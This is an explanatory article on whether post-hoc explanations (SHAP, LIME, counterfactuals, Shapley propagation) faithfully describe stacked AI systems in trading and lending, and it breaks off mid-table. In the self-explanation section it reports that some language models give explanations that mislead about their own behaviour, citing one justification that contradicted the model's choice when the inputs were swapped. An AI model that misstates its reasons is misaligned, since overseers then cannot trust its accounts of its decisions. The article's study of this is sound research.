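# Faithfulness of Explanations for Stacked AI Systems in Financial Decisions

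## What stacked financial AI systems are and what makes an explanation faithful

A stacked financial AI system is a trading or lending system in which one model's output is an input to the next, and the final output is a financial decision such as a share order or a refusal of credit. In a typical trading stack, a language model turns news into numbers, a deep neural network forecasts returns, and a policy (a rule learned by trial and error) turns the forecast into an order. Several methods can give the people who run or supervise such a system an explanation of why it acted as it did. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what actually produced the output. Many explanations read well but are not faithful, and telling which ones are requires tests on the system itself.

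Researchers have published several of these systems. In *News-Aware Direct Reinforcement Trading for Financial Markets* (2025), the Gemini-2.5-flash language model scores news items from 1 to 5 for sentiment and for risk, a second network takes the scores and past prices as input, and a final layer chooses the trade. The system in *Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (Long, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has no separate forecaster. FinGPT, a language model for financial text, labels the day's news on each of 44 large US companies, and a learned policy combines the labels with price indicators. *Hybrid LSTM and PPO Networks for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) covers the link between forecaster and policy, feeding a forecasting network's predictions into a portfolio policy. There is much less evidence on whether such chains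 can be explained faithfully. Most of it comes from single components or from credit scoring, so it can be applied to full trading systems only with caution.

### One trade from headline to order

An invented fund worth $1 million trades an invented carmaker's shares at $50 each and already holds 600 of them. One morning the carmaker raises its delivery targets.

1. A language model reads the headlines and returns a news score of +0.6, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
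2. A deep network takes the news score and the last sixty days of prices and forecasts a return of 0.8% over the next five days.
3. The policy takes the forecast, the news score, the share's recent volatility and the current holding, and its output is an order for 1,000 shares.
4. A fixed risk limit caps any single holding at 5% of the fund, which is $50,000 or 1,000 shares. With 600 already in the fund, the limit trims the order to 400, and 400 is what goes to the market.

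The news score reaches the policy both directly and through the forecast. Much information is lost because a whole morning of headlines becomes one number. For example, *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading* (Darmanin and Vella, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a monthly strategy for a stock, with an explanation and a weighted list of features (model inputs, such as last week's return). The trading agent receives only one number from this output, the recommended direction multiplied by a strength, so the explanation can affect the trade only through that number.

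The policy in step 3 comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves a rule by acting and collecting a numerical reward. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, used it to trade Bitcoin and Tesla shares, and their set-up gives the standard terms a concrete form. The state is the list of numbers that the policy receives each day, fifteen in their case, among them the latest return, several price indicators, the date, a news score and the position held the day before. The action is short (a bet on a falling price), flat (no position) or long (a bet on a rising one). The reward is the return in excess of simply holding the asset. The policy maps states to actions, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the expected value of

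$$G_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

which adds up the future rewards $r$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The rule that a policy network learns is stored in its weights, and reading them would not explain any single order. The network in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) has 421 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 30 outputs, which makes nearly half a million weights. The learned rule can also depend on factors an observer would not consider. In the system of Neagu and colleagues, each change of position costs 0.2%, and the state includes yesterday's position, so the policy can learn to hold when a trade would not cover its cost. The explanation "It kept the shares because the outlook was good" could then be wrong even on a day when the outlook was good, because the policy may have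 held to avoid the trading cost.

### Three readings of "why did it buy?"

Someone asking about a trade may want to know what moved a model's output. In the invented trade, that means which inputs led the policy to order 1,000 shares. They may instead want to know what determined the executed order. That answer has to include the cap and the 600 shares already in the fund, because without them the market would have received an order for the full 1,000. Or they may want to know what made the trade profitable, which depends on how the share price moved in the following days. Faithfulness concerns only the first two questions, because nothing that happened after the trade can have caused the model's output or the order.

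*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an order can depend on the steps after the forecast. The study took an archive of its own agent's forecasts on Polymarket, a market where contracts pay one dollar if an event occurs, and replayed them at the same prices under five trading rules. Staking a flat $10 on every forecast that showed an advantage over the market price lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to that advantage lost 55.5%, while the full set of rules for selection, sizing and risk gained 15.9%. All five rules are fixed formulas with no reinforcement learning. The archive holds only 59 decisions, so the returns are weak evidence about which rule is best. The replay still shows that identical forecasts led to different orders, so an explanation that covers only the forecast leaves out part of the cause.

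Profit is easy to confuse with the other two matters. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) fed news features from a language model to a trading policy, after choosing the prompt by how well the features ranked later returns. In the second half of 2025, the policy had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 1.00 with news features, against 0.81 for a policy with prices alone. In the first half, during a tariff shock, the ratios were −0.41 with news features and 0.01 without. Results varied a great deal across the five training runs behind each figure, and no first-half difference was statistically significant, so the reversal is suggestive at best. It still illustrates that a feature can predict returns without improving the policy's results.

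A system's performance record can come from a different configuration than its description suggests. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model analysts whose reports feed a coordinator that sets stock weights. The system's paper-trading account returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 14.4%. However, that account ran on deterministic fallbacks, and the team compared the configurations that used language models in retrospective replays. An explanation that credited the 34.5% return to the analysts' reading of the news would therefore identify the wrong component.

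### Where explanations come from

An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, because a person can follow its calculation directly. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives decision trees and generalised additive models as examples. In a decision tree, the reader follows a path of if-then rules, while a generalised additive model adds up a separate effect for each input. In the invented fund, only the risk limit is simple enough to follow directly.

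There are two kinds of explanation for the other components. A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, usually by running the model many times on changed inputs. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are common post-hoc methods in finance.

SHAP is a family of methods that estimate attributions, meaning a number for each feature's share in one output. The numbers are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

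$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their values from a baseline, a reference input that the method compares with the actual one. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ switches from its baseline value to its actual value. The fraction is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the features in $S$ switch before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching feature $i$ over all possible orders.

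Suppose the policy buys only if the news score and the forecast are both positive, and write 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. (This treats the two as separate inputs and ignores that the forecast partly depends on the news score.) With neither present the output is 0, with only one it is still 0, and with both it is 1. For two features each fraction equals 1/2, so

$$\phi_{\text{news}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

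The forecast gets 1/2 by the same sum, and together the two account for the whole difference of 1. Without the good news the system would have bought nothing, although an attribution of 1/2 might suggest that it would have bought half as much. If the policy instead buys when either signal is positive, the sum becomes ½(1−0) + ½(1−1), which is again 1/2 for each, but the system would still buy without the good news. A reader who sees only the attributions therefore cannot tell which of the two rules the system uses.

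*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical applicant who is refused a loan. The applicant's short credit history and high card balances together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally between credit history and card balances, so a letter giving the two largest reasons would cite the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card balances alone would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the cited reasons.

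SHAP also has two practical difficulties. First, an exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. That takes 32,768 runs for fifteen features and is infeasible for 421, so most implementations estimate the result or use the structure of a particular model to shorten the calculation. Second, someone has to choose the baseline. The carmaker's +0.6 may get a large attribution if the baseline is a day with neutral news, but it gets an attribution of zero if the baseline is a day with equally good news.

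LIME explains one output by fitting a simple linear model to slightly altered copies of the input. For the carmaker, it would generate many versions of the policy's inputs, such as a news score of 0.5 with a forecast of 0.9%, and record the order that the policy gives for each. It would then fit a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and use the coefficients as the explanation. The analyst chooses how widely to spread the copies, and this choice can determine the explanation. Under the both-signals rule, copies close to the original all lead to the same purchase, so every coefficient is zero. With a wider spread, some copies cross the threshold and the coefficients are positive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this kind of sensitivity, where small changes in the data lead to very different explanations, among the general weaknesses of such techniques.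 SHAP and LIME can also rank the same features differently.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have received an offer with £45,000. For the carmaker, one counterfactual might be that a news score below zero would have meant no purchase. Another is that the full order of 1,000 shares would have gone through if the fund had held no shares beforehand. An advantage of such statements is that anyone with access to the system can check them by rerunning it. However, "smallest" is hard to define because there is no natural way to compare a 0.6 drop in a news score with a reduction of 600 shares. Several counterfactuals can also be true at once, and the choice of which one to present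 affects what the reader will take to be the cause.

### Faithful and merely convincing

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. "The system bought because the carmaker raised its delivery targets" is a very plausible rationale for a trade, but it is false if the policy would have placed the same order with a neutral news score. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Six of the fifteen inputs in the system of Neagu and colleagues encode the calendar, so a faithful account of some trade might have to cite the day of the week, which few investors would find convincing.

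Expert reviews tend to measure plausibility. Darmanin and Vella asked ten people, half of them senior finance professionals, to rate their language model's rationales from 1 to 3 for economic soundness, "fidelity" (resemblance to professional practice) and attention to risk. Such ratings help weed out bad strategies, but a rationale could get top marks on all three without having influenced the agent's trades.

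### Three families of test

The most direct way to test faithfulness is to delete or alter inputs and watch the output. A comprehensiveness test removes the features that an explanation gives as reasons and measures how far the model's score for its original answer falls. A large fall is evidence that the explanation is faithful. A sufficiency test keeps only those features, so a small fall is the evidence of faithfulness. A third measure, infidelity, applies to attributions and is the squared error between the change in score predicted from the attributions and the actual change.

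Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results even in the two-signal example. If the rule needs both signals, the explanation "it bought because of the news" gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness, because removing the news cancels the purchase. It gets the worst possible score on sufficiency, because keeping only the news also cancels the purchase. If the rule needs only one of the two signals, the scores are reversed. The tests can also create inputs that never occur in practice, such as very positive news on a day when every price indicator points to a crash. The model's response to such inputs may reveal little about its response to real days.

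Another family of tests intervenes on an internal step, changing it while the rest of the system stays fixed. Someone could leave the carmaker's headlines as they are, overwrite the news score with 0 and run the later steps again. Suppose the policy's order drops from 1,000 shares to 900, but the risk limit still trims it to 400. The news affected the policy's output but not the final trade. Stacked systems suit this kind of test because the values passed between models can be overwritten. The replay by Wang and colleagues intervenes on the trading rules in this way. Yang instead compares policies with different inputs. That comparison is evidence of what news features are worth to a policy trained with them, but it doesn't show whether a particular policy relied on them in a particular trade.

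The remaining family asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the system will do on similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this to the self-explanations of 18 language models. A model answered a question, for instance whether a person with a certain profile earns more than $50,000, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real profile that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

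$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has closed a third of the remaining gap, and the score is 0.33. Over 7,000 pairs of questions the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger.

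That is decent evidence that self-explanations carry real information about behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements by single models, and none involved trading. In a stack, the observer would have to predict a trade order that the language model only partly controls. An explanation can also help with prediction without describing the computation inside the model, so a good score here does not replace an intervention.

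### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that a good explanation may not pass every available test, even when the tests belong to the same family. They construct a model with four features whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They compare three sets of attributions, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

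| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The attributions in the top row perfectly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 alone bring the score to only 1 out of 20, because feature 1 affects this model's score mostly in combination with other features. All three measurements are correct, but they test different claims: that the attributions predict the effect of single changes, that the named features are enough on their own, and that the model depends on them.

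The example is constructed, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how often they happen in real credit or trading models. It also covers only tests that change inputs, applied to attributions and to selected sets of features. For these tests, Shanklin and colleagues set out eight published criteria in a common form and argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, just as "near" is incomplete without saying near to what. To complete it, someone has to specify what the explanation claims, which altered inputs count as a fair comparison and how to combine the results, and the purpose of the explanation should guide those choices. An applicant who wants to correct an error in a credit file needs to know which single change would have mattered most, and a method that divides up joint effects can hide that. A single faithfulness score for a trading stack is open to the same doubt,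 and it is also unclear whether the score refers to the 1,000 shares that the policy ordered or the 400 that the fund bought.

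## Tracing one decision through a chain of models

A bank that buys credit scores runs a small stacked system. Another company's model turns an applicant's payment record into a score, and the bank's own model combines that score with other information to estimate the risk of the loan. If the bank explains only its own model, the main reason for a refusal may be "low credit score", which doesn't tell the applicant what lowered the score. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a method for tracing such a decision back to the original records. The same method could trace a trade back through a policy and a forecaster to the day's news, though the paper includes no test on a trading system.

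### Passing the shares back

The method starts at the decision and works backwards. Suppose the bank's model rates an invented applicant's risk 10 points higher than a baseline applicant's.

1. Explain the bank's model on its own. Its attributions are 6 points for the credit score and 4 for high card balances, which the bank measures itself.
2. Explain the credit score on its own. It is 60 points worse than the baseline applicant's, and the attributions are 45 for missed payments and 15 for a short credit history.
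3. Convert the units. The 60 points of credit score account for 6 points of risk, or 0.1 each, so missed payments get 4.5 points of risk and the short history gets 1.5.

Together with the 4 points for card balances, the shares still add up to 10. A feature that feeds several intermediate models collects a share through each of them. The share of feature $j$ in the final output is

$$\psi_j = \sum_m \phi_{jm}\,\frac{\psi_m}{s_m - s_m^{0}}$$

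where $s_m$ is the value that intermediate model $m$ passes on, $s_m^{0}$ is its value for the baseline, $\phi_{jm}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in that value, and $\psi_m$ is the share of that value in the final output. Chen and colleagues call this the generalised rescale rule, and longer chains simply repeat it. The total stays the same at every step because the attributions $\phi_{jm}$ for one intermediate value add up to $s_m - s_m^{0}$, which cancels the denominator.

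Each component can have its own explanation method, as long as the attributions add up to the change in that component's output. Chen and colleagues use an exact method for decision trees, an exact formula for linear models and an approximation called DeepLIFT for neural networks. They also average the results over many baselines, because a single baseline can distort them. When they explained an image classifier against an all-black baseline, dark pixels got very little credit even where the object was black.

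If every model in the chain is linear, the rule gives the exact Shapley values. Otherwise it gives an approximation, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) had already acknowledged in a workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. For example, the conversion in step 3 treats every point of credit score as worth 0.1 points of risk, but the bank's model may respond only when the score falls below a cut-off. In that case it matters which records pushed the score below the cut-off, and a constant conversion rate can't capture that.

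When an intermediate value equals its baseline, the formula would divide by zero, so the rule sets the ratio to zero. For example, if a good headline adds 0.4 to a news score and a bad one subtracts 0.4, the score ends up at its baseline and both headlines get a share of zero, even though removing either one might have changed the order. Averaging over many baselines makes such coincidences less important.

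### The consumer-score experiment

To test the method on a lending chain, Chen and colleagues built one from a public data set of applications for home equity credit lines. They removed a ready-made risk score from the data and divided the other 22 features among three models. A "fraud" model made of decision trees received three features, and a "credit" model, a small neural network, received nine. The "bank" model, also made of trees, received the remaining ten features and the other two models' scores. The three roles are only simulated, since all three models learned to predict whether the applicant would repay. The bank model was a modest predictor. Given one applicant who repaid and one who did not, it would rank the one who repaid as more likely to repay about 68% of the time.

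In an explanation of the bank model alone, the two scores were among the most important inputs. When Chen and colleagues passed the shares back, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. Oddly, a short time since a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, which might be an artefact of how the data set codes people who never missed one. A lender could not have noticed this pattern from an explanation that stopped at "credit score".

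They checked the attributions with an ablation test, a stepwise version of the comprehensiveness test. They replaced features with baseline values in order of their attributions and measured how far the average output moved. The experiment covered 1,000 applicants, 100 baselines, and the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions. They compared the rescale rule with LIME and with KernelSHAP and IME, which both estimate Shapley values by running the whole chain on many sampled inputs. The rescale rule did about as well as the best of these methods. It was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, and about ten times faster than LIME, which did much worse on the test.

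Results on other chains were similar. In one, an image network passed 100 numbers to a set of decision trees, which decided whether a handwritten digit was a zero. The rule matched IME and beat KernelSHAP and LIME, again in about a tenth of the computing time or less. In the workshop paper, Chen and colleagues used a recurrent network, a type common in price forecasting, to feed a tree model on simulated data with 60 features. The rule did slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples and IME with 4,000.

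In the journal version of *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) renamed the method G-DeepSHAP. They say it gives biased estimates of the exact Shapley values and recommend it mainly for debugging and for finding patterns worth a closer look. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either running an exact method to completion or using an interpretable model. None of their chains contained a language model or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the results are at best indirect evidence about trading stacks.

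### A chain small enough to check by hand

The bias is easy to see in a trading stack with two inputs. Let $a$ be 1 if the headline is good and $b$ be 1 if the price is rising. Both are 0 in the baseline and 1 today. The language model receives both inputs and returns a news score of 1 only if both are 1. The trend network returns a score of 1 if the price is rising. The policy buys only if both scores are 1, and today it buys.

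An explanation of the policy alone gives each score 1/2, as in any rule that needs two signals. The next step divides each score's share among its inputs. The news score depends equally on the headline and the price, so each gets 1/4. The trend score depends only on the price, so the price gets its full 1/2. In total, the headline gets 1/4 and the price gets 3/4.

The exact calculation treats the whole chain as a single function of $a$ and $b$, without using the intermediate scores. That function returns a purchase only when both inputs are 1, so each gets 1/2.

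| What the method explains | Attributions |
|---|---|
| The policy alone | News score 1/2, trend score 1/2 |
| The chain, passing shares back | Headline 1/4, price 3/4 |
| The chain as one function | Headline 1/2, price 1/2 |

All of these add up to 1, but a risk manager who received the middle row would conclude that the price mattered three times as much as the headline, even though removing either one cancels the purchase. The distortion comes from the trend network, which is redundant. Whenever the news score is 1, the price must be rising, so the trend score is also 1. If the fund deleted the trend network and let the policy follow the news score alone, it would make the same trades, but passing the shares back would give the price and the headline 1/2 each. The policy's own attributions don't reflect the redundancy because they include a case the chain can never produce, a news score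 of 1 with a trend score of 0.

An ablation test would not detect the error. The purchase disappears whichever input the test replaces first, so both sets of attributions for the chain get the same result. The good scores in the consumer-score experiment therefore support the ranking of features more than the exact proportions between them.

Shares at the points where models connect are still useful. Chen and colleagues also used a tree model to combine the predictions of five mortality networks. The shares showed that a high prediction from one network lowered the combined prediction. Someone checking a trading stack would want to know about such a reversal, and attributions for the original inputs alone would not show it.

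### Later work in banks

Two 2026 papers on bank forecasting apply Shapley values to whole systems. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) concerns the systems US banks use for stress tests and estimating loan losses. When two runs give different forecasts, its method calculates a Shapley value for each changed input. The earlier run serves as the baseline, so analysts don't have to invent one.

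Mei and Lin, who work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote in a personal capacity, ask in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) which model was responsible for a wrong forecast. Banks commonly answer this question with a "walk" that replaces one predicted quantity at a time with the actual one and assigns each change in the forecast to the quantity just replaced. Mei and Lin use a simple sales forecast to show that the result depends on the order of replacement. The model predicts a price of $2 and 16 units sold, or $32 in sales, while the actual figures are $1 and 10 units, or $10. If the walk corrects the price first, the price accounts for $16 of the $22 error and the volume for $6. If it corrects the volume first, the price accounts for $10 and the volume for $12. The Shapley value averages the two orders, assigning $13 to the price and $9 to the volume.

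For loan losses, the components are models of default, prepayment and the share of a loan lost after default. Three components give only eight combinations, and the extra calculation usually takes a few seconds even for a large portfolio. The number of combinations depends on the number of components, not the number of inputs to each, so a similar analysis of a trading stack could also be quick. It would identify the component that accounted for most of an order, but not the headline or price that led to it.

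### Why real stacks are harder

The exact answer in the two-input example came from wrapping the chain in one function that takes the original inputs, runs every component and returns the executed order. Anyone who can run the system can then apply SHAP or LIME to that function. Wrapping solves only some of the problems of a real stack.

This approach works well when the intermediate values mean nothing to a person. A forecaster may pass the policy a vector of 100 numbers, and "component 37 was high" doesn't usefully explain a trade. Neither the wrapped function nor the rescale rule requires anyone to interpret component 37. Someone still has to decide whether a feature of the news is a headline, a sentence or a word, and what text should replace a missing one.

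Wrapping also accounts for interactions across components, such as the redundant trend network, and for thresholds, such as the cap on the carmaker holding. In that trade, the cap kept the news from affecting the purchase. If the fund had held no carmaker shares, neutral news would have lowered the policy's order from 1,000 shares to 900 and cut the purchase by 100. The wrapped function gets both cases right, but an explanation that is correct for one day may be wrong for a day with a slightly different holding.

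Random sampling is harder to deal with. A language model may return a news score of 0.6 on one call and 0.4 on the next for the same headlines, and some policies draw their actions at random. A rerun with an altered headline could then produce a different order by chance. Mei and Lin calculate attributions on each simulated path and average them. For a trading stack, the average would describe what the system tends to do. To explain one order, the fund also needs a record of the values drawn that day.

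The policy's decision also depends on earlier orders, because its inputs include the 600 shares those orders left in the fund. A wrapped function that covers a single day treats this holding as given. To trace the holding further back, the function would have to start weeks earlier and rerun every decision since. Even this rerun would not reproduce history if the fund's own orders had moved the market price.

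By June, a fund may have retrained the policy that placed an order in March, and a supplier may have replaced the language model. Wrapping is then possible only if the fund has kept the old weights, prompts and model versions. Without them, the fund would be testing a different system from the one that placed the order.

Wrapping can be impossible when the chain includes a closed third-party model. A fund that rents a language model can usually send it altered headlines, but a bank cannot normally ask a credit bureau to score thousands of altered versions of an applicant. The rescale rule does not need these queries. Chen and colleagues propose that the bank send the bureau the share of the decision attributed to the credit score. The bureau would then divide that share among the underlying records and return the result, so neither company would reveal its model. However, both would have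 to cooperate and use the same baselines, and the attributions would still have the bias shown in the two-input example.

### What wrapping costs

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose the carmaker trade has five headlines and fifteen other inputs, counting the sixty days of prices as one. Each baseline then requires 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If one run of the chain takes a second, mostly for the language model, the calculation takes about twelve days per baseline.

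Most of those calls would be repeats. Five headlines have only 32 combinations, so the fund can store 32 news scores and run only the forecaster and the policy a million times. At a millisecond per run, that takes about 17 minutes. The shortcut fails if the language model also receives the other inputs, or if its answers vary so much that each combination needs many calls. With 100 baselines, as in the consumer-score experiment, the runs take about 29 hours.

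Sampling with 4,000 runs, the number that Chen and colleagues used for IME, cuts the time from twelve days to a little over an hour, even without storing any scores. But sampling adds noise to the attributions, and it can be hard to tell when there have been enough runs. Tracing the holding in the carmaker back over sixty trading days would mean as many as 1,200 inputs, which would make exact calculation impractical and sampling much less reliable.

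### The impossibility results

Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power. People often use attributions to judge what would happen if an input changed a little, for instance whether slightly better news would have led to a larger order. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of models, some widely used attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

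The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the actual input. The proof also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be flexible enough, as neural networks of moderate size are, to combine any given behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

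Three invented policies that depend only on the news score show the idea behind the proof. Each orders 500 shares at the baseline score of 0 and 1,000 at today's score of 0.6.

- The order rises steadily with the score, so better news would mean a larger order.
- The order peaks at 1,100 shares when the score is 0.4 and falls from there, so better news would mean a smaller order.
- The order stays at 1,000 for every score above 0.3, so slightly better news would change nothing.

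Completeness forces the attribution to be 500 in every case, so an auditor who sees only that number cannot tell the policies apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such sets of models exist for any input, any feature and any pair of local behaviours. Their theorem states this in terms of a test that uses attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

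Sensitivity is the test's lowest chance of reporting "falling" for any model that falls, and specificity is its lowest chance of not reporting "falling" for any model that rises. A test with a sensitivity of 90% has a specificity of at most 10%. Someone who ignored the model and reported "falling" nine times out of ten would do at least as well. The three policies rely only on completeness, which the rescale rule also satisfies, so passing shares back through a chain does not avoid the problem.

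The theorem concerns worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, three of images and five of tables, including one of credit card applications. For 20 examples per network, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably, and no method did well on images. The networks were small and none made trading decisions, but the credit data resemble a lender's.

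The results do not invalidate Shapley values as a way to divide the difference from the baseline. They also do not apply to linear models, where attributions do reveal local behaviour. For any model, the slope is still a reliable guide to the effect of tiny changes. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and finds that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. In a trading stack, that would favour giving all the carmaker's news one attribution, rather than giving each of five similar headlines its own.

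Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. In one example, they test whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives only five runs for the same reliability. They also show that, in the worst case, no test of this kind can achieve this with far fewer runs. Models with more structure may need fewer, but researchers don't yet know for which tasks the existing faster methods are guaranteed to work. Whether neutral news would have changed the carmaker order is a much narrower question, and one rerun answers it if the fund has saved every component and none of them is random.

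## Explaining a reinforcement-learning portfolio agent after the fact

In a trading stack, the policy chooses each trade, so an explanation of a trade has to account for the policy even when every earlier step is clear. There is little research on this. De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) reviewed the field in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent* and found only four earlier attempts to explain a reinforcement-learning agent that manages a portfolio. Their study, one of those four and a 2026 thesis together apply most of the standard post-hoc methods. All three explain a policy on its own. The agents trade on prices and indicators calculated from prices, with no input from a language model, so the results cover only one part of a stacked system.

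### How PPO trains the agent

All three studies include an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The algorithm trains two things side by side. One is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The other is a value estimate $V(s)$, a prediction of the total future reward from state $s$. After a stretch of simulated trading, the algorithm compares each day's result with the prediction. In its simplest form the comparison is

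$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the day's reward and $s'$ is the next state. A positive $A$, called the advantage, means that the action turned out better than expected, and training then makes that action more likely. PPO limits how far one update can go by maximising

$$\min\big(R\,A,\ \text{clip}(R,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $R$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps $R$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the policy gave a purchase a 10% chance, and the purchase did well. Raising the chance to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so one lucky week is unlikely to change the policy much.

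The agent uses the value estimate during training, but once it is trading, the policy alone produces the order. Explaining the value estimate therefore does not necessarily explain the trade, which matters for the earliest of the three studies.

### Integrated gradients and a benchmark from hindsight

Integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, works for models whose slope a computer can calculate, such as neural networks. The attribution of feature $i$ is

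$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + z\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dz$$

where $F$ is the model's output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the baseline. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the bracket in front is the total change in the feature.

Averaging the slope matters when an output levels off. Suppose an order rises steadily from 500 shares at a news score of 0 to 1,000 shares at 0.3, then stays at 1,000. At today's score of 0.6 the slope is zero, so a method that used only today's slope would attribute nothing to the news. Between 0 and 0.6, the slope is about 1,667 shares per point for the first half and zero for the second, so the average is about 833. Multiplying the average by 0.6 gives 500 shares, the whole difference between today's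 order and the baseline order.

Guan and Liu (2021) used this method in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* on two agents that divided money among the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. One agent used PPO, and the other used A2C, a related algorithm without PPO's clipping. The training data covered January 2009 to June 2020, and the test data covered July 2020 to the start of September 2021. The agents received four common indicators of trend and momentum for each stock, and an estimate of how the stocks move together.

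Guan and Liu explain $Q$, the expected future reward of holding a given portfolio in a given state. They set one indicator to zero for all 30 stocks, move it back to its actual values and add up the integrated gradients across the stocks. Because the portfolio stays fixed throughout, an indicator can get a large weight for raising $Q$ even if the policy would have chosen the same portfolio without it.

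They also replace the exact slopes with linear regression coefficients, assuming that an indicator's influence on its own later values fades according to a power law. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues object that the explanation is only as good as this linear approximation, which may miss complex patterns in what the network does.

Guan and Liu judged the weights against a hindsight benchmark. For each day, they calculated the portfolio that an investor who already knew the returns would have chosen, then fitted a linear model relating that portfolio's gains to the four indicators. They measured the correlation between an agent's four weights and the four hindsight weights for each day. They then repeated the comparison with hindsight weights averaged over 20 days, since an agent that plans ahead should do better on the longer horizon.

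| Method | Correlation, one day | Correlation, 20 days | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.024 | 0.090 | 35.0% |
| A2C agent | 0.030 | 0.078 | 34% |
| Support vector machine | 0.034 | −0.006 | 26.2% |
| Random forest | 0.052 | −0.015 | 6.5% |
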